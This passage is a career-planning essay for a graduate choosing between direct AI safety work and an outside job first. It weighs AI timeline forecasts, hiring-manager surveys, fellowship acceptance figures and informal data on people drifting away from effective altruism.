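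Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) offers a more detailed challenge. It compares worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought grants that in the 2027 case fewer people will be working on the problem and the risk of AI systems seizing control is probably higher. But a later date gives the field time to train researchers, raise money and understand the problem better. A later date also changes what people gain by preventing a takeover, since a world without one can still go badly, for instance if a few people end up controlling nearly everything.

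In the note's two sets of estimates, the future after an averted takeover is 29 percent and 54 percent more valuable if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. By these estimates, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk there by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. It favors dates nearer 2035 for donors, and even later dates for work on making the future better once people have avoided a takeover. It calls many of the inputs guesses and says a slightly different model could reverse the ranking of the dates.

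The argument for focusing on 2027 depends on the words "experienced" and "immediately," so it is much weaker for the graduate if she would spend most of that year learning the basics. That doesn't mean an outside employer is the better place to learn them.

The choice also depends on which mistake is easier to correct. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Broad Timelines* expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if timelines turn out to be long, and thinks work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if they turn out to be short. Someone who starts direct work and then learns that there is more time can usually still train. Lawsen pointed out that it is easier to leave a PhD early than to enter one suddenly, which makes training somewhat reversible too. But someone who learns that timelines are short only when AGI arrives learns it too late to act.

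### Current forecasts

Several prominent forecasts of AI timelines became much shorter during 2026. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) that there is at least a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved. He cited estimates by METR, an independent evaluator, of the longest tasks that AI completes about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. Clark didn't think AI could yet invent radical new ideas, but he argued that most progress in AI comes from methodical engineering, which AI can increasingly do.

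On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, saying they expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest among them, had put the chance of it happening before 2029 at 50 percent. The biggest reason for the change was an uncertain estimate from METR that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

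Others are close to this view. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years, according to an October report, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a roundup that also covers many skeptics.

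The philosopher Toby Ord takes a longer view. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), which introduces an interview with him, came out in August, before METR's estimate. It gives 2038 as Ord's date for the point he treats as the deadline for alignment, though Wiblin adds that he can't rule out its arriving within nine months. Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright university graduate who still has to learn a senior job. He thinks that could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. He wants governments to prepare for early arrival while building institutions and treaties that take many years, and he warns against using uncertainty as an excuse to pick the most convenient date.

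Recent experience favors the shorter forecasts, at least on what AI can do. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened and finds that superforecasters, AI researchers and Todd himself mostly expected slower progress. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI solving an open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on total employment or GDP, which fits Ord's point that powerful systems may take time to change the world.

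The time horizon that matters for the graduate is the period with the best chances to help, not any of these dates. Todd makes this point in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, and says the period could include the 10 or 15 years after AGI if change is gradual. He thinks everyone should plan for at least five or ten years.

Suppose, though, that she takes Clark's 60 percent literally, starts a two-year outside job in January 2027, and assumes that nothing she does after automation will matter. If automation doesn't come by the end of 2028, she has a total of 30 years to work. If every year counts equally, the job would have to boost her later work by only about 18 percent to justify the delay. If each year in the short scenario counts ten times as much, the boost would have to be about 114 percent. So even with a very short forecast, the answer depends on how much more she thinks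 her work would matter in the short scenario.

### Why a graduate and an official may plan differently

In May 2026, Todd described three scenarios he uses to think about this to Zershaaneh Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In the first, companies automate AI research within a few years, and the resulting feedback loop leads to AGI by about 2030 or even 2028. In the second, shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop improving and further growth in computing becomes too expensive, so progress could plateau for several decades. He finds the third increasingly unlikely.

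Todd thinks a senior official can concentrate on the first scenario, because the official already has influence and would gain relatively little from more training. A student starting college may not graduate before that scenario is over. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be 10 or 100 times as able to help as a new graduate, so it can make sense for the student to bet on the second scenario and accept the risk of being too late. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Todd describes two curves: a person's ability to help rises with time, while the value of extra help falls as more people take up the problem. The best year to aim for is around where the curves cross, which for most young people is somewhat later than the shortest forecasts.

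The choice depends heavily on that multiple of 10 or 100. Suppose a patient path achieves nothing in the short scenario but ten times as much as rushing in if there is more time. The student should then choose patience unless the short scenario is more than 90 percent likely. If the patient path achieves only twice as much, the threshold falls to 50 percent, and if it achieves 30 percent more, the threshold is about 23 percent.

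Ten years of direct work would also make the student experienced, and if the official went into AI policy, many of their ten years may have been direct work. Todd's argument is therefore a good reason to start on a path that leads to influence in the 2030s, even one that offers little in 2027, but a weaker reason to spend the first two years at a company that doesn't lead there.

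## Moving into AI safety, directly or after another job

Whether an outside job leads toward AI safety depends partly on what employers in the field look for. In 2025, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours asked 38 people who run leading AI safety organizations whom they wanted to hire and how applicants could prepare. Barnes reported in *Survey results* (2025) that these leaders struggled most to find great chiefs of staff (who take work off an executive's hands), people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who already know the field.

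Several respondents thought that a talented person, or one with one to three years of relevant experience, could get hired for work other than technical research after a fellowship or a short introductory AI safety course from BlueDot. One to three years of experience also seemed to be plenty for policy work. Respondents strongly urged applicants to publish their work, including blog posts, videos and software, because employers want to see that they can do the job and take initiative.

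These answers suggest that a short outside job is better than a long one, and that some people don't need one at all. But Barnes reported themes without saying how many respondents supported each. The respondents also described the people they would like to hire, who may differ from those they actually hire.

In late 2025, MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said many technical organizations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired people who needed little supervision. These organizations most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong reference from someone in the field whose standards they knew. An outside employer can teach a graduate to work independently, but her manager there usually can't give her that kind of reference.

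Public job listings also look discouraging for beginners. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 openings at eight AI safety organizations on June 17, 2026. About four of them (6 percent) had an entry-level title or asked for no more than two years' experience, while 46 percent had senior titles. This is a small sample from a single day, and a job with no stated minimum experience may still be open to a beginner.

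### How much outside experience counts in each role

For research roles, the people MATS interviewed most wanted "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance. An ordinary corporate job gives little practice at this. Most technical organizations now want people who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda, but a majority expected people who open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the routine work. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring, the field has a strong supply of young researchers but is short of senior ones who could mentor them. The graduate can't fill that gap after two years at a consultancy.

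Outside experience counts for more in engineering. Frontier AI companies have separate jobs for building safety research into products. These jobs require skills that engineers usually develop over years in industry, and the companies mostly fill them from their existing engineering staff. The MATS interviewees also found that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools, because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept. Organizations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, which is another reason to avoid an outside job that consists mostly of routine programming.

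In policy, the most useful outside employer is a government. Interviewees told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how officials make rules, and that people learn much of this only by working in government. This finding is less certain because MATS spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research, but it fits the survey by Barnes and Todd, whose respondents also found it hard to hire people with policy experience. A year on a legislator's staff would therefore be close to training for a job in AI safety policy.

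Outside experience seems to help most in operations and management. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career review from 80,000 Hours, reports that employers in two surveys of the field had the most difficulty filling senior posts such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and director of operations. A top candidate might have run operations while a startup grew from a handful of people to 30, or from 30 to 100. Few graduates will have done that after two years in a junior post. Many AI safety organizations also prefer to train and promote their own early-career staff, because they can't find experienced managers who understand their thinking. One expert would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organization's leaders on questions of strategy, such as how to budget if AI timelines are short.

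### The direct route

Matt Beard, an 80,000 Hours adviser who also wrote that career review, describes the direct route in a 2026 guide, *How to speedrun your AI safety job search and upskilling*. He thinks efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can move into the field within three months.

Beard recommends that people start with a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening, which takes about seven weeks at half an hour a day. By the end, they should be able to convince someone in the field, in a 30-minute conversation, that they understand the main problems and a few possible solutions. At the same time, they should find out what suits them through small experiments that take a weekend or a few evenings, such as writing about a think tank's report or building a data dashboard. Beard then recommends applying for fellowships and a few jobs before feeling ready, and talking to as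 many people in the field as possible. Anyone who isn't getting offers should take on projects with clear goals and publish the results. 80,000 Hours noticed one person because he had built a platform for matching people with AI safety jobs, and it went on to hire him.

Beard's evidence comes from advising hundreds of people. He says almost everyone he advised who found work in AI safety followed these steps, but he doesn't say how many followed them and didn't find such work. He adds that people with little relevant experience may first need to spend about a year in an outside job such as software engineering, congressional staffing or communications.

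The best-known example of the direct route is Daniel Ziegler. According to 80,000 Hours, he could already code when he left college, and he emailed Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, to ask how best to get into technical safety. He then spent six weeks with a housemate studying deep reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. They read 20 to 30 important papers and practiced writing the main algorithms. OpenAI's safety team hired him as a research engineer. 80,000 Hours thinks this put him at least several years ahead of where he would otherwise have been. However, Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, so the case is at least six years old, and a beginner today competes with many more people who have read the same papers.

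In a more recent case, a software engineer quit in the summer of 2023, expecting to need years of preparation, but by their own account found a job in AI policy three months later. The engineer had been volunteering at CeSIA, an AI safety center whose director was a friend. When a policy expert needed someone to run an international event, the director suggested the engineer, who had seen the advertisement but ignored it because it was for an intern with event-planning experience. The work was mostly operations. The event went well, but the engineer found the job extremely hard with so little supervision, and would now insist on a fixed amount of weekly mentoring before accepting such a job.

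Both are selected success stories, and each person had advantages that many graduates lack. One got advice from a leading researcher, and the other had a friend who ran an organization in the field. Nobody has counted how many people studied for six weeks or volunteered for three months and then gave up.

Better figures are available for fellowships. MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 program and made 126 offers, about one for every 17 applicants, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. By its own count, MATS has trained 446 fellows, and about 80 percent of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. The program looks like a reliable way into the field for those who get a place, though, as with selective firms, selection may explain much of its alumni's success. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 respondents credited it with improving their research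 or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The survey was voluntary, and alumni who were doing well were probably more likely to respond.

Some people get into AI safety with almost no experience. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is by an applicant who had no background in machine learning and had barely worked before. Eight of the nine research groups they applied to rejected them, as did two other fellowships, but the ninth group accepted them.

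Three months is probably optimistic for most people. A MATS fellowship alone lasts 12 weeks, not counting the time spent applying. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells readers to expect about a year of study and job hunting, and to make sure they can afford it. Jim, a career changer who describes his search in *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, looked at nearly 120 opportunities in 2024 and sent 24 job applications before joining the staff of MATS. If the direct route takes the graduate a year without pay or much supervision, she gives up less direct work by taking an outside job than it first seems.

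### Coming back from an outside job

One hiring manager looks for experience in a normal workplace whenever filling an AI safety role, and has interviewed people because of their logistics experience. This manager now leads a team in the field, despite having been turned down for every effective altruism (EA) grant, fellowship and job they applied for. Another person spent about three years running EA groups in Germany on grants, and wished they had first worked for a year or two at a consultancy or a fast-growing technology company. They had no manager and little mentorship while running the groups, and thought they would have learned many skills faster elsewhere.

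Yet experienced people often apply to AI safety organizations and hear nothing after the first round. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, the blogger gergo (2025) blames a lack of safety context, meaning a working knowledge of AI risk, the field's debates and what each organization is trying to do. One skilled professional applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, failed in the first round and couldn't see why. Soon afterward, the same person attended an effective altruism conference and told gergo that the rejection now made sense.

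Employers have practical reasons to care whether candidates already know the field. 80,000 Hours points out that senior staff often make decisions on behalf of an organization's leaders, and that a team that expects AI to transform the world within ten years will spend its money differently from an ordinary nonprofit. Busy teams also hesitate to teach a new hire this background. For senior posts, gergo expects many managers to choose a less experienced person who knows the field over a veteran who might argue with them about which risks matter.

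How much context a person needs depends on the job. gergo lists it as less important for experimental research, information security, communications and operations, and more important for strategy, fundraising within the movement and management. Within operations, 80,000 Hours wants senior staff to have it but expects less from someone who builds a payroll or IT system. David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety group, told gergo in a reply that he doesn't care whether applicants know the community's jargon or its famous people. He wants them to have thought seriously about AI risk and to expect advanced AI fairly soon, though he warned that other managers may be stricter.

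The diagnosis is hard to check because rejected applicants rarely get feedback. Some may lose out to stronger candidates. One commenter suspected prejudice against older people, though another, who had just turned 50, had found the field open to his ideas. Missing context is easier to fix than missing experience, because a person can do much of the reading in a few weeks while keeping an outside job.

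Contacts take longer to build, and they may matter more for people who come back at a senior level. Barnes, commenting on gergo's post, guessed that more than 80 percent of senior hires in the movement are made without a public advertisement, compared with about 20 percent of junior hires. If he is roughly right, a graduate can find most junior jobs on a job board today, but if she returns in ten years as an experienced manager, she will hear about most suitable jobs only through people she knows.

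### How many people drift away

She may also never return. Value drift was one of the reasons Todd gave for doubting long training, and two informal studies have tried to measure it. In the first, *Empirical data on value drift*, Joey (2018) looked back at 38 people he had met during his first year in effective altruism. He divided them by commitment, using donations of 50 percent or 10 percent of income as a rough guide. Five years later, 9 of the 16 more committed people and 8 of the other 22 were still about as involved as before, so 21 of the 38 had drifted. Most of those he talked to had once been very confident that they would stay.

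Todd (2020) compared this sample with five others in *More empirical data on value drift*. He counted people as having dropped out if they had both left the community and stopped doing work it considers valuable.

| Group | Period | Share who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Joey's more committed contacts (16 people) | 5 years | About 12%, with another 31% less involved |
| Joey's less committed contacts (22) | 5 years | 64% |
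| Early team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (17) | 9 years | 18% |
| Everyone at a 2014 weekend retreat (69) | 6 years | 14% |
| Speakers at the same retreat (24) | 6 years | 4% |
| People who took the 2014 EA Survey (about 1,500) | 4 years | About 40% |
| Members who had pledged to donate | 5 years | About 23% |
| People who made large career changes after 80,000 Hours' advice (about 27) | About 2 years | 0% |

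Todd concluded that people with friends and colleagues in the movement rarely leave. He estimated that about 10 percent of the most engaged and best connected become less involved over five years, compared with about 30 percent of enthusiasts with few social ties to it.

Most of these samples are tiny and consist of people whom Joey or Todd's colleagues happened to know. The survey figure is even cruder. Peter Hurford, whose estimate Todd was reporting, compared the 885 people in the 2018 survey who said they had joined by 2014 with the roughly 1,500 who had answered in 2014, so anyone who skipped the later survey counts as having left. All the data also predate the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, and Todd had warned that a scandal could drive people away. Most importantly, none of the samples compares people who took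 outside jobs with similar people who didn't, and a person can leave effective altruism and still work on AI safety.

However, even a modest risk that the graduate never returns to AI safety matters. On a 30-year horizon, a two-year outside job needs to make her only about 7 percent more productive to break even if she is certain to return. That figure rises to about 19 percent if the job adds a 10 percent chance that she never returns, and to about 53 percent if it adds a 30 percent chance.

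People can stay away even if their values haven't changed. One commenter on Joey's post argued that circumstances usually change first, such as when someone moves to a city where they know nobody in the movement, and that values follow. High pay can also keep people away. One reader of the critique by Adekoya and colleagues thought someone on a six-figure technology salary might decide to keep donating rather than go through the trouble of changing careers. Adekoya and colleagues add that the best time to return is hard to judge and that returning always involves some risk, so people may put it off.

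One person who did return, and now works on technical AI safety, spent nearly three years at an early-stage startup, which they think was probably longer than they needed. They hired people, dealt with investors and learned a lot from founders who were much more accomplished than they were. While there, they kept in touch with effective altruism through friends, conferences and the EA Forum. They now recommend short spells at high-performing organizations.

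### Combining the two routes

The graduate can apply for both kinds of job at once and compare offers. Beard suggests people might spend about a quarter of their application time on dream jobs, half on their main target and, depending on their situation, the rest on outside jobs where they could build specific skills for a year. One person used to apply for the most ambitious jobs first and work down, but now thinks it is better to get a decent backup offer early, because three or four rejections in a row can be discouraging.

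If she takes an outside job, it should resemble the one she eventually wants, such as a legislator's office for policy, a growing startup for operations, or a strong machine learning team for engineering. Joey saw a second advantage in specializing. A person with a degree in development economics has fewer tempting ways to leave altruistic work than one with a degree in economics. This nearly reverses 80,000 Hours' early advice to stay flexible, and it makes sense only for someone who is more afraid of losing her motivation than of having chosen the wrong field.

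She can also stay involved in AI safety while she works elsewhere. 80,000 Hours recommends that people who take this route attend conferences, volunteer or donate 1 percent of their income. Part-time contract work for an AI safety organization may help her more, because someone in the field would see her work and could recommend her. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that employers and applicants both use such contracts too little, though these can be hard to find at first.

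Finally, before she starts an outside job, she should set a date to reconsider, perhaps 12 or 18 months in, and apply for AI safety jobs on that date even if she is due for a promotion. The replies will be better evidence of whether the outside job is helping than her own impression. Setting a date is also useful if she goes directly into AI safety. One EA Forum commenter compares short grants to academic postdocs and says that one is normal and two are fine, but that someone who still has no lasting job after that should probably look outside the field as well.
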